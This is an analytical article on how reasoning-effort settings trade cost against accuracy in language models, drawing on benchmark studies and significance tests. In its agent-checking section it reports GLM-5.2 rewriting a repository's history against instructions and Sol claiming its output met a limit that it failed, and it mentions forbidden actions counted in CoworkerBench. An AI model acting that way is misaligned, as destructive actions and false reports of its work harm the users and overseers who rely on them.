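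Comparing high with a mix of medium and xhigh also shows how little the shape of the curve around high means. If a buyer sent a random 59% of tasks to medium and the other 41% to xhigh, the average cost would be $0.59 \times 0.29 + 0.41 \times 0.63 \approx \$0.43$, the same as high, and the average score would be $0.59 \times 56 + 0.41 \times 59 \approx 57.2$. High scores 0.2 points less than the mix, well within rounding.

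#### Cost per correct answer

When a benchmark marks each task right or wrong, a buyer can also calculate the cost per success by dividing the cost per run by the share of runs that succeed. With the numbers used earlier, 2 cents and 0.6 at low, 7 cents and 0.8 at high, a success costs $2/0.6 \approx 3.3$ cents at low and $7/0.8 \approx 8.8$ cents at high. Choosing the level with the lower cost per success can be a mistake. If a success is worth a dollar and a failure nothing, a run at high is worth $80 - 7 = 73$ cents on average after its cost, and a run at low is worth $60 - 2 = 58$ cents. The buyer should pay for high, because each extra success costs 25 cents and is worth a dollar. Cost per success is the right number mainly for someone who can tell when an answer is wrong and can keep trying at the same level until one is right.

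Index points don't convert into correct answers this way. Version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October, gives 25% of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. The coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 accounts for 15% of the index, so a model's score on it would have to rise by $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ points to raise the index by one. Two effort levels a point apart on the index could differ noticeably on one kind of work and not at all on the others.

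A model's score on the index can rise while its performance falls on the work a buyer cares about. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the index but 3 points lower on the company's separate index for coding agents. This example compares two models, but an average over mixed tests can also hide a decline on one kind of task between effort levels.

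#### Options that another option beats

A buyer who cares only about score and cost can rule out some options without knowing what a success is worth. An option can be ruled out if another scores at least as well and costs less, or scores higher at the same cost. The remaining options make up the Pareto frontier. Artificial Analysis, in *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026), found that every effort level of Terra could be ruled out this way in favor of some level of Luna or Sol. Someone who had tested only Terra would have found its best level and still overpaid.

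The frontier moves quickly. In early September, it included every level of GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol at max effort scored within a point of Astra and cost $0.72 a task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. By November 17, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra's score at about 15% of Astra's cost.

Scores and costs from different versions of the index don't belong on one chart, though, because mixing versions could make a higher level look cheaper than a lower one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, which uses version 4.1.1, lists the model at 61 points and $1.67 per task. The model scored 57 on version 5, and the September figures for the same model and level are 53 points and $3.26. The version 4.1.1 page also lists the cost of evaluating Astra at max as $3,013, so few buyers will want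 to redo the whole index at five levels. Buyers can use the published curve to narrow the choice and then test two or three levels on their own tasks.

### Where the extra money goes

An average cost per task mixes easy tasks with hard ones. To measure what higher effort costs when it isn't needed, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every level. On those tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the increase was much smaller for most models. From low to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, the cost rose by a factor of 2.5 for Sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by a factor of 4.5 for Sol, from $0.27 to $1.24 a task.

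In the same analysis of published runs from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each level, Sol's cost rose 4.2 times and Luna's 13.6 times. Luna's figure is based on only the 4 tasks it solved at every level, so it could easily change with a different selection of tasks. Both models' figures cover only tasks they also solved at the lowest level, so the extra spending was wasted by definition. The figures don't measure the cost of hard tasks, where some of the extra spending may have been useful.

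Most of an agent's bill on DeepSWE was for input, which made up 69–91% of the cost at every level shown. Because every call includes the accumulated history, the input grows faster than the number of calls. If every call adds about the same amount of text, a run of $n$ calls processes

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

units of it. For Sol's increase from 14.7 to 28.4 calls on SWE-Bench Pro, the formula predicts that the input cost should rise by a factor of $(28.4 \times 29.4)/(14.7 \times 15.7) \approx 3.6$, which is close to the measured factor of 3.5.

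The same arithmetic explains why switching reasoning off raised Luna's bill. Going from 5.4 calls to 21.5 should multiply the input cost by about 14, and the measured cost rose by a factor of about 12, from $0.0021 to $0.0258. No saving on reasoning tokens could make up for that. This can't happen on AIME and GPQA, where the model gets one call and has no history to send back, but accuracy can collapse instead. Luna's AIME score fell to 25.3% with reasoning off.

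#### Counting the time spent waiting

People also pay for slow answers with their time. Sun and colleagues added this to the bill:

$$C_{\text{full}} = C_{\text{API}} + \frac{w\,N_{\text{out}}}{3600\,r}$$

Here $C_{\text{API}}$ is the provider's charge, $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number of tokens the model generates, $r$ is the number it generates per second, and $w$ is an hourly wage, set at the US average of $33.54. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every level, the charge at xhigh was $1.24 and the full cost was $4.62. The $3.38 difference pays for $3.38/33.54$ of an hour, or about six minutes.

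This assumes the user does nothing else for those six minutes. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight should set $w$ close to zero, and someone who answers email in the meantime should probably set it somewhere in between. On the other hand, the formula leaves out time spent in a queue and running tools. It's most useful for checking whether the choice of level depends on the value of the user's time. If it does, the API bill alone is a poor basis for choosing a level.

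#### Starting low and paying for more only after a failure

A buyer who can check answers can use more than one level. Sun and colleagues calculated the results of "naïve laddering", in which each task first runs at the lowest reasoning level and then, only if it fails, once more at the highest. Laddering matched or improved on the highest level's success rate for every model and benchmark, but their method almost guaranteed this because it counted a task as solved if either recorded run had solved it. Laddering therefore kept all the successes of the highest level and added any that only the lowest level had achieved.

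If low effort costs $c_L$ per task and succeeds with probability $p_L$, and the highest level costs $c_H$, laddering costs $c_L + (1-p_L)c_H$ per task on average. This is cheaper than running every task at the highest level whenever $c_L < p_L\,c_H$. With the earlier numbers, the average is $2 + 0.4 \times 7 = 4.8$ cents instead of 7. The actual average may be a little higher, because tasks that fail at low effort tend to be harder and may cost more than average at the highest level.

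In the study, laddering saved a median of 25.3% across models on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, four of the eight models cost more with laddering. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88% more, which is possible only if its runs at low effort cost nearly as much as its runs at max effort. Counting waiting time raised the saving for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench from 4.8% to 19.5%, but lowered Kimi K3's from 30.5% to 19.6%.

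Part of laddering's success comes simply from having two attempts. The DeepSWE runs allow a fairer comparison, in which every policy gets a second attempt after a failure. For Sol, the results were:

| First attempt, then retry | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task | Extra cost per extra solved task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 | $2.83 | |
| low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 | $4.94 | about $12 |
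| xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 | $7.56 | about $73 |

Two attempts at xhigh solved the most tasks. The last 3.1 points added $2.25 to the cost per task, so each additional solved task cost $2.25/0.031 \approx \$73$. That is cheap for a bug that would take an engineer a day, so the more expensive policy is the right one there. All of this depends on a check that reliably detects failures. Software often has tests that can do this, but essays and legal opinions don't.

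### Benchmarks on which more effort did not help

The best-known evidence against paying for more reasoning effort comes from a much larger set of agent runs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They compared higher and lower reasoning effort for four of the models, in 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. They report in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs.

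The results section is worded more carefully. Higher effort produced "equal or lower accuracy" in 21 of the 36 combinations, a category that combines ties and declines. A majority of 36 is at least 19, so if three or more of the 21 were ties, higher effort lowered accuracy in at most half of the combinations.

Even without any ties, 21 out of 36 is close to what coin tosses would give. If every comparison were equally likely to go up or down, the probability of 21 or more going down would be

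$$\sum_{k=21}^{36} \binom{36}{k}\frac{1}{2^{36}} \approx 0.20.$$

The count doesn't show that higher effort does harm. Luck alone would produce a split at least this bad for higher effort in one experiment in five, and the split is even less surprising because ties are counted with declines. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) also explain in the preprint of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that, because of high costs, most evaluations were single runs without statistical checks.

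Higher effort failed to improve the measured score in 21 of the 36 comparisons, which is still evidence against the view that effort helps everywhere. If higher effort raised the score in 80% of such comparisons, we would expect about 7 failures, and 21 would be extremely unlikely. The comparisons share models and benchmarks, so they aren't independent, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to that alone.

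It is less clear how far this applies to current models. The models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. The Claude comparison was between no reasoning and a "high" setting with a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens, a much smaller change than moving to xhigh or max today. In the newer sweep by Sun and colleagues, seven of eight models scored higher on AIME at their highest level than at their lowest reasoning level. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, five improved, one tied and two declined. Higher effort seems to improve scores more reliably in mathematics than in agent work, although the agent scores come from far fewer runs.

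Web research may reward it least. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports the results of four models on more than 150 tasks, such as finding datasets and verifying facts:

| Model | Level | Score | Cost per task | Time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | low | 54.9% | $0.31 | 413 s |
| | high | 54.8% | $0.46 | 375 s |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | low | 53.1% | $0.24 | 159 s |
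| | high | 55.0% | $0.55 | 461 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | low | 49.9% | $0.05 | 390 s |
| | high | 47.9% | $0.14 | 631 s |
| GPT-5 | low | 49.6% | $0.25 | 526 s |
| | medium | 48.6% | $0.35 | 469 s |
| | high | 48.1% | $0.39 | 582 s |

FutureSearch considers GPT-5 the most striking case, because its score falls at each step, and describes a "3-point accuracy penalty". The fall in the table is 1.5 points, which is 3% of the original score. Three scores that differed only by chance would fall at each step one time in six. If the 150 tasks were marked right or wrong, each score would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.51/150} \approx 0.041$, or 4 points, and no difference in the table is larger than 2 points. FutureSearch gives no intervals for the scores.

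FutureSearch suggests that models with more room to reason second-guess good early findings and pursue marginal sources. This is plausible, since reasoning can't make up for a page the model hasn't found, but the scores are too close together to need an explanation. The differences in cost are much clearer. Every step up in effort cost more, and Gemini 3 Flash cost nearly three times as much at high as at low. For a buyer with similar work, the only result in this sweep that might justify the higher cost is the 1.9 points that Claude 4.6 Opus gained.

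Counting the user's waiting time changes the comparison. At the wage that Sun and colleagues used, the 302 extra seconds that Claude 4.6 Opus took at high would cost $2.81, nine times the $0.31 that high added to the bill. Claude 4.5 Opus, however, finished 38 seconds sooner at high than at low. That time is worth about $0.35, more than the $0.15 that high added to the bill. High was therefore cheaper for a user who waits for the answer, although FutureSearch describes it as "paying a premium for nothing". This assumes that the difference in speed came from the setting and not from how busy the servers were.

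## The case for comparing levels task by task

The average score at each level shows how many tasks a model solved but not which ones. If a model solves 70 of 100 tasks at medium and 70 at high, it may have solved the same 70 both times, or it may have solved 40 at both levels, another 30 only at medium, and the other 30 only at high. If a company moved these tasks from medium to high, the same ones would succeed in the first case, but 30 that used to succeed would fail in the second.

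Two models with nearly equal totals can still differ on many individual questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists pairs of models with nearly equal scores on public benchmarks. One pair, a Mistral model and Llama 3 8B, had totals only one question apart on Winogrande, a set of commonsense questions, but there were 241 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

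Sun and colleagues found that a higher effort level often doesn't solve everything a lower one does, though users could easily assume it would. On Terminal-Bench, each of their eight models failed at its highest level on at least one task it had solved at its lowest. A user's single run can be one of these failures, and the aggregate score doesn't show them. This is the best argument for comparing levels task by task, and it matters most to people who already have something that works, because they have the most to lose from a change.

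### Gained and lost tasks

A task-by-task comparison sorts the tasks into four groups. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, the results at high and xhigh were:

| | Solved at xhigh | Failed at xhigh | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solved at high | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Failed at high | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 73 | 16 | 89 |

The 5 tasks that Sol solved only at xhigh are gained tasks, and the 8 it solved only at high are lost tasks. The total fell by $8 - 5 = 3$ from high to xhigh. It would also have fallen by 3 if Sol had gained 13 tasks and lost 16, so a tester who wants to make this table has to keep the result of every task at every level, not just the totals.

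### The exact McNemar test

The 76 tasks with the same result at both levels can't help decide which level is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the 13 that changed. If the two levels were equally good on average, each changed task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The test gives the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed gains and losses, in either direction. With $g$ gained and $l$ lost tasks, this probability, the p-value, is

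$$2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(g,l)} \binom{g+l}{k}\frac{1}{2^{g+l}},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For Sol, the sum is $1 + 13 + 78 + 286 + 715 + 1{,}287 = 2{,}380$, so the p-value is $2 \times 2{,}380/8{,}192 \approx 0.58$. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama, uses a standard Python function for the same calculation:

```
from scipy.stats import binomtest
binomtest(5, 13, 0.5).pvalue   # 5 gained out of 13 changed
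```

Here are the results for three steps up in effort that Sun and colleagues report:

| Model and benchmark | Step | Gained | Lost | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | high to xhigh | 5 | 8 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSWE | high to xhigh | 7 | 12 | 0.36 |
| Inkling, GPQA | low to medium | 21 | 5 | 0.0025 |

Thirteen tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 5 to 8 more than half the time, so Sol's result is no evidence that xhigh is worse. Claude Sonnet 5's result is hardly better evidence, although its total fell from 90 to 85 of the 113 tasks. But a fair coin would produce a split as uneven as Inkling's only about once in 400 times, so medium is very probably better than low on questions like these.

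The test is more sensitive than comparing intervals because matching results by task removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. One of Sun and colleagues' tests illustrates this, though it compares two versions of a benchmark rather than two effort levels. Sol at xhigh solved 34 of 44 tasks on the original SWE-Bench Pro and 26 on the corrected version. The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap, and a test that treated them as results on unrelated tasks would give a p-value of about 0.06. But Sol lost 8 tasks and gained none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all 8 changes would go in the same direction with probability $2/2^8 \approx 0.008$.

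Small comparisons are often inconclusive. If five tasks change and all five are losses, the p-value is $2/32 \approx 0.06$, so at least six tasks have to change before the result can fall below the customary threshold of 0.05. With so few changes, it also matters which version of the test a tester uses. In one comparison in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, a common approximation gives 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. The difference is unimportant, but a tester who reports only the 0.049 will make a borderline result look firmer than it is.

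#### Testing many pairs of levels

A model with five settings has ten pairs of settings to compare. If all the settings were equally good and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 would still be $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. To limit such false positives, Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. Sun and colleagues applied it to their comparison of the two versions of SWE-Bench Pro. Five of the eight models had declines with p-values below 0.05, and all five stayed below 0.05 after the correction.

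The correction has to cover every comparison the tester looked at, including the ones left out of the report. Inkling's p-value of 0.0025 becomes 0.025 if it is the smallest of ten. But the eight models have 27 pairs of neighbouring settings on GPQA, and someone who searched all of them for the most striking split would have to multiply by 27, which gives 0.07.

Inkling's improvement is still credible, because its accuracy over all attempts rose from 65.3% at low effort to 81.2% at medium, and the intervals are well apart. The McNemar test used much less of the data. It counted a question as solved if any of the four attempts was right, so a question that went from one right answer to four counted as no change.

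### How many losses chance produces

The McNemar test compares the number of gains with the number of losses, so it can't establish whether any particular loss is real. Sol might really be worse at xhigh on all 8 tasks it lost and better on all 5 it gained, or all 13 changes might be luck.

Suppose a model has the same probability $p$ of solving a task at both levels and attempts it once at each. The task counts as lost if the lower run succeeds and the higher one fails, which happens with probability $p(1-p)$. Twenty such tasks with $p = 0.5$ would produce five losses and five gains on average, even though the effort level made no difference. The probability of at least one loss among them is $1 - 0.75^{20} \approx 0.997$. All eight models lost at least one task on Terminal-Bench, which is what we should expect if each model has a fair number of tasks it solves only some of the time.

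Models do solve many tasks only some of the time. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), agents spend a simulated working day in an office, and each task is run three times. GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort solved 32 of 94 tasks on some runs but not all. If we pick two different runs of such a task at random, the chance that the first succeeded and the second failed is 1 in 3. Comparing two random runs of every task would therefore show about $32/3 \approx 11$ tasks lost, or 11% of the total, with no change in effort. Sol lost 9% of its tasks between high and xhigh. The models and tasks are different, so this doesn't show that all of Sol's losses were luck, but luck alone could produce a loss rate of 9%.

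#### Why four runs do not remove the problem

On DeepSWE, which had four runs per task, Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, and as lost only if it was solved at the lower level and all four runs failed at the higher one. Even by this seemingly strict definition, all five models lost tasks between every pair of neighbouring levels. GPT-5.6 Luna solved only five tasks at its lowest level, and it solved all five at its highest. Each of the other four models lost at least one task between its lowest and highest levels.

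But the rule mostly changes which tasks produce false losses. If a model has a 0.2 probability of solving a task at both levels, at least one of four runs at one level succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$, and all four runs at the other level fail with probability 0.41. The chance of a false loss is $0.59 \times 0.41 \approx 0.24$, nearly as high as the 0.25 for a single run of a task with $p = 0.5$. The rule therefore rarely produces false losses on tasks that the model solves half the time, but it often does on hard tasks that the model solves only occasionally.

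On GPQA, random guessing alone can produce gains and losses. Each question has four options, so four guesses include the right one with probability $1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$. If Inkling guessed on a question at both levels, the question would count as a loss with probability $0.68 \times 0.32 \approx 0.22$. About 23 such questions would be enough, on average, to produce all five of its losses.

A stricter count uses the same data but includes only tasks that succeed in all four runs at the lower level and fail in all four at the higher one. If a task has the same success probability $p$ at both levels, the chance of such a complete reversal is $p^4(1-p)^4$, which is at most $1/256$. Even if all 113 DeepSWE tasks had $p = 0.5$, where reversals are most likely, chance would produce only 0.4 of them on average, so several would be good evidence that the higher level hurts performance on some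 tasks.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge most of this in a footnote, where they write that reversals persist in the repeated runs "at rates comparable to chance". The tone of their abstract is hard to reconcile with this, since they write there that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved." Both statements are true, but a reader who sees only the abstract will probably conclude that higher effort damages the model's work on those tasks. The data support a weaker conclusion that is still useful to a buyer, which is that one success at low effort doesn't guarantee success on another run, at high or low effort.

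### What a second attempt reveals

If the lower level really could solve tasks that the higher one can't, mixing levels should help. Laddering, which retries low-effort failures at the highest level, seems to help. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Sol's success rate to 88.6%, from 83.0% with xhigh alone. The extra successes were all tasks that Sol had solved at low and failed at xhigh, but a second attempt at xhigh would also have solved some of them.

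The DeepSWE comparison, which gives every policy a second attempt, separates these explanations. For Sol, retrying at xhigh instead of repeating low effort was worth 17.2 points, but starting at low instead of xhigh brought no extra successes. The same was true of the other four models:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
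| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 61.5% |

For GLM-5.2, which has no reasoning level below high, "low" means high and "top" means max. For the others, "top" means xhigh. If low effort were especially good at tasks the top level fails, the middle column could have been the largest. It never is, so the advantage of laddering is its lower price. These are averages, so low effort might still do better on a few tasks.

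#### How far the success probabilities moved

The table can also be used to estimate how much effort changes the success probability of individual tasks. Write $f_1$ and $f_2$ for a task's probability of failure at the lower and higher level. Two attempts at the lower level both fail with probability $f_1^2$, one at each level with probability $f_1 f_2$, and two at the higher level with probability $f_2^2$. The average squared change in success probability is then

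$$\overline{(f_1 - f_2)^2} = \overline{f_1^2} - 2\,\overline{f_1 f_2} + \overline{f_2^2},$$

where the bars mean averages over tasks. For Sol, this is $0.404 - 2 \times 0.232 + 0.201 = 0.141$, and its square root is about 0.38. Moving from low to xhigh therefore changed the success probability of a typical task a great deal, by far more than chance would suggest. Squaring removes the sign, so the figure doesn't separate improvements from declines, but the higher success rates suggest that most of the change was improvement.

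Going from high to max, GLM-5.2 gained 18 tasks and lost 8 under the any-of-four rule, but most of the 8 lost tasks were probably not much worse at max. The average squared change is only $0.473 - 2 \times 0.425 + 0.385 = 0.008$, a typical change of about 0.09. If that average were exact, at most 3 of the 113 tasks could have moved by 0.5 or more in either direction, since each would add at least 0.25 to the sum of squares. The estimate is rough, with only four runs per task and level, but it is a better guide to GLM-5.2 than the list of lost tasks.

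### Evidence that more reasoning can do harm

Higher effort may still do real harm. A longer run has more chances to go wrong, and researchers have documented several ways it does. Someone choosing a level needs to know how much of that evidence is about effort settings.

#### Reasoning past the right answer

The most direct evidence comes from cutting reasoning short and making the model answer from its reasoning so far. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) did this after every reasoning step in several models that work with images. It distinguishes verbose overthinking, where the model keeps reasoning after it could have answered correctly but still ends up right, from harmful overthinking, where it ends up wrong. Stopping each run at the first point that gave a correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average.

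In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement on six text models. They cut each run at many points and sampled 16 answers at each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

Both studies use the correct answers to choose the best stopping point, which exaggerates the harm of continuing past it. Suppose a model in the second study had a 50% chance of being right wherever it was cut off. With 16 answers at each stopping point, the measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.125. An average run had about 32 stopping points ($8{,}281$ tokens in steps of about 256), and the highest of 32 measurements would typically be around 0.75. Accuracy would seem to fall by 25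 percentage points from the peak to the end even though it had never changed. Runs that are right at every stopping point or wrong at every one don't have this problem, so the exaggeration in the average is probably much smaller, but some of the 9 points must come from it.

Caldarella and colleagues offer a good reply to part of this objection. Harmful overthinking was more than twice as common on questions with free-form answers as on multiple-choice questions (0.24 compared with 0.11). If models were merely reaching the right answer by luck and then losing it, the rate should be higher on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are easier. So further reasoning probably does lead at least some models from correct answers to wrong ones.

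Lower effort would not necessarily help. Caldarella and colleagues also tried methods that stop reasoning early without access to the correct answer. These cut redundant reasoning by up to half but did not reduce harmful reasoning. Lower effort also shortens reasoning without access to the correct answer, and it may end the reasoning before the right answer appears as easily as before a wrong one does.

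#### Long runs and hard problems

A second group of studies compares long responses with short ones. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analysed 960 responses by a small Nemotron model to problems from AIME 2024 and found that accuracy dropped sharply as responses got longer. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), 221 of 312 long responses contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", and those responses were 12% less accurate than the rest.

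An alternative explanation is that hard problems cause both long responses and wrong answers, just as severe illness causes both long hospital stays and deaths. *When More Thinking Hurts* notes that length tracks difficulty. *Know When to Stop* partly addresses this by comparing responses of similar length, and finds that wrong ones contain more repeated calculation and self-contradiction. But a model stuck on a hard problem will also recalculate and contradict itself, so these signs of confusion may result from the difficulty rather than cause the failure.

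Experiments that vary the amount of reasoning on the same tasks avoid this confusion. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found tasks on which accuracy fell as models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 reasoned for longer. However, the researchers had to build those tasks specially, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports a similar decline on factual questions, where a model can't make up for missing knowledge by reasoning. These results suggest that longer reasoning is more likely to reduce accuracy on some kinds of work than others, but they come from models that are more than a year old.

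#### Stopping both levels at the same point

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) compared effort levels in two gpt-oss models on 198 GPQA questions and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They cut each high-effort run at the point where a lower-effort run on the same question had finished reasoning, for example after 600 tokens, and compared the answers the two runs favoured at that point. The runs at low or medium effort were ahead in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points.

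Most of this gap arose because the lower-effort run had finished while the high-effort run was usually still working, so it is weaker evidence against high effort than it appears. Carlon and colleagues checked this by stopping every run at 512 tokens. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points to its lead. Pairs in which both were still reasoning contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences within those pairs was clearly distinguishable from chance. High effort could also be more accurate when it was allowed to finish.

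A user who will cut the model off after a few hundred tokens should choose a lower effort level, because an answer the model was ready to give is better than one it had to give partway through its reasoning. This is no reason for a user who can wait to avoid high effort.

#### More checking by agents

Sun and colleagues had a language model label the steps in a sample of agent runs and found that agents checked their own work more at higher effort. Between its lowest and highest annotated levels, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on Terminal-Bench tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. The extra checks did not change the result in either group.

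Sometimes the extra work may have caused the failure. On a task to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 at max rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the benchmark required it to keep. Its lower-effort run left the commit alone and passed. In another case, Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's check of that limit. These examples show how more effort could hurt, but each is a single run. GLM-5.2 might not rewrite the history if run again at max, and it might do so at a lower level.

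#### Net losses on whole benchmarks

The best evidence that an effort setting does harm would be clearly more losses than gains on a large set of tasks. *CaveBench* (2026) found this for Gemini when it compared low and high effort on the same 200 questions, in which models reason about a physical apparatus from images. Gemini's score fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 correct answers to 16, while Sol's rose from 59.5% to 74.0%.

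The published totals put bounds on the McNemar p-value, even without the number of gained and lost questions. Gemini lost 15 more questions than it gained. The p-value is 0.00006 if it lost 15 and gained none, and 0.04 if it lost all 31 that it had answered correctly and gained 16. Gemini's decline is therefore hard to attribute to chance, although the questions come in groups of ten about the same kind of apparatus and aren't fully independent. Sol's fall from 70% to 50% on one apparatus is much weaker evidence, because it is a drop from 7 correct answers to 5, and even two losses with no gains give a p-value of 0.5.

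Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, published a full task-by-task comparison. Their benchmark has 240 tasks that test how well a model works in a team, and each model gets a score only on the tasks it can solve alone. They ran each test three times, at the model's lightest reasoning setting and at high, and counted the tasks on which the average result rose or fell. The p-values come from a sign test, which is the same coin-toss calculation:

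| Model | Lightest | High | Better | Worse | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 82.2 | 41 | 22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 79.4 | 27 | 13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 | 78.7 | 33 | 10 | < 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 36 | 17 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 40 | 29 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 56.1 | 18 | 36 | 0.02 |

At high effort, Kimi K3.1 Pro got worse on twice as many tasks as it improved on. Holm's correction for the six models raises the p-value to about 0.08, so the count alone isn't conclusive. But Wu and colleagues traced much of the decline to tasks in which the model has to notice a problem that nobody has assigned to it, where its success rate fell from 52% to 27%. At high effort it wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89, so it read less of the team's files and missed the problem.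 This large change in behaviour is directly connected to the failures, which makes it much stronger evidence of harm than the p-value.

The other five models improved overall at higher effort, but all six scored lower on tasks about handling conflict. In these tasks, the model negotiates with a teammate who pushes for a worse deal and threatens to walk away. Across the six models, 46 results got worse and 20 got better (p = 0.002), a difference that would remain significant after correcting for the benchmark's eight kinds of task. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in on 90% of runs at the lowest effort setting and 96% at high effort.

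CoworkerBench shows a milder version of the same pattern, in which extra effort still improved restraint, but by less than it improved task completion. Across nine models, Barres and colleagues found that higher effort reduced failures to take required actions by an average of 30%, and forbidden actions by only 10%.

It is debatable whether the conflict results count as harm. Wu and colleagues gave a model half a point for holding firm without reaching the best deal and nothing for giving in. But across all the models they tested at default effort, deals reached after giving in kept 93% of the best possible joint value, compared with 92% for deals reached by holding firm but missing the best one. Runs where the model gave in also ended in agreement 97% of the time, compared with 61% for runs where it held firm but missed the best deal. On this evidence, a user who wants a tough negotiator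 has reason to be wary of high effort, but one who mainly wants the two sides to agree may prefer the runs that scored zero.

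## Whether the setting is the only thing that differs between runs

Every calculation so far has assumed that runs at two levels differ only in the effort setting. If they differ in other ways, a larger sample won't fix the problem. For example, if a harness silently converts both "low" and "medium" to low, a comparison over ten thousand tasks will look like strong evidence that medium effort brings no benefit. A limit that mostly stops long runs can be worse, because it can make a helpful setting look harmful.

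### When the label and the setting don't match

A request often passes through other software before it reaches the model, and each program on the way may translate the level. Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute, accepts seven levels, from none to max, for any model. Most models have fewer, so Inspect converts the request into something the model accepts. UK AISI's *Reasoning* documents the conversions, including these:

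| Model | Level requested | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash and later, Gemini 4 Argon | minimal | Inspect sends low and logs a warning |
| Gemini 3 and later | high, xhigh or max | Inspect sends high |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | anything from minimal to max | Inspect sends high |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 | none | The model still reasons |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | low | Inspect sends low, but DeepSeek runs it at high |

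If someone used Inspect to run Mistral Medium 3.5 at each effort level from minimal to max, all six runs would use the same setting. The scores would still differ a little, and a reader could easily mistake those differences for a trend.

Gemini models can lose their highest effort level in the same way. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has an xhigh level, as Willison's grid showed, but a harness that follows the table above converts xhigh requests to high. The tester would pay for a second set of runs at high and conclude that xhigh adds nothing.

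Inspect's conversion of the effort setting for Claude Fable can reverse the order of the levels. Fable always reasons, so when a tester selects "none", Inspect leaves out the instruction about thinking and the model reasons at its default level, which is high. In a comparison of "none" with "low", the runs labelled "none" would therefore contain more reasoning. If they also scored better, the tester would wrongly conclude that reasoning lowers scores.

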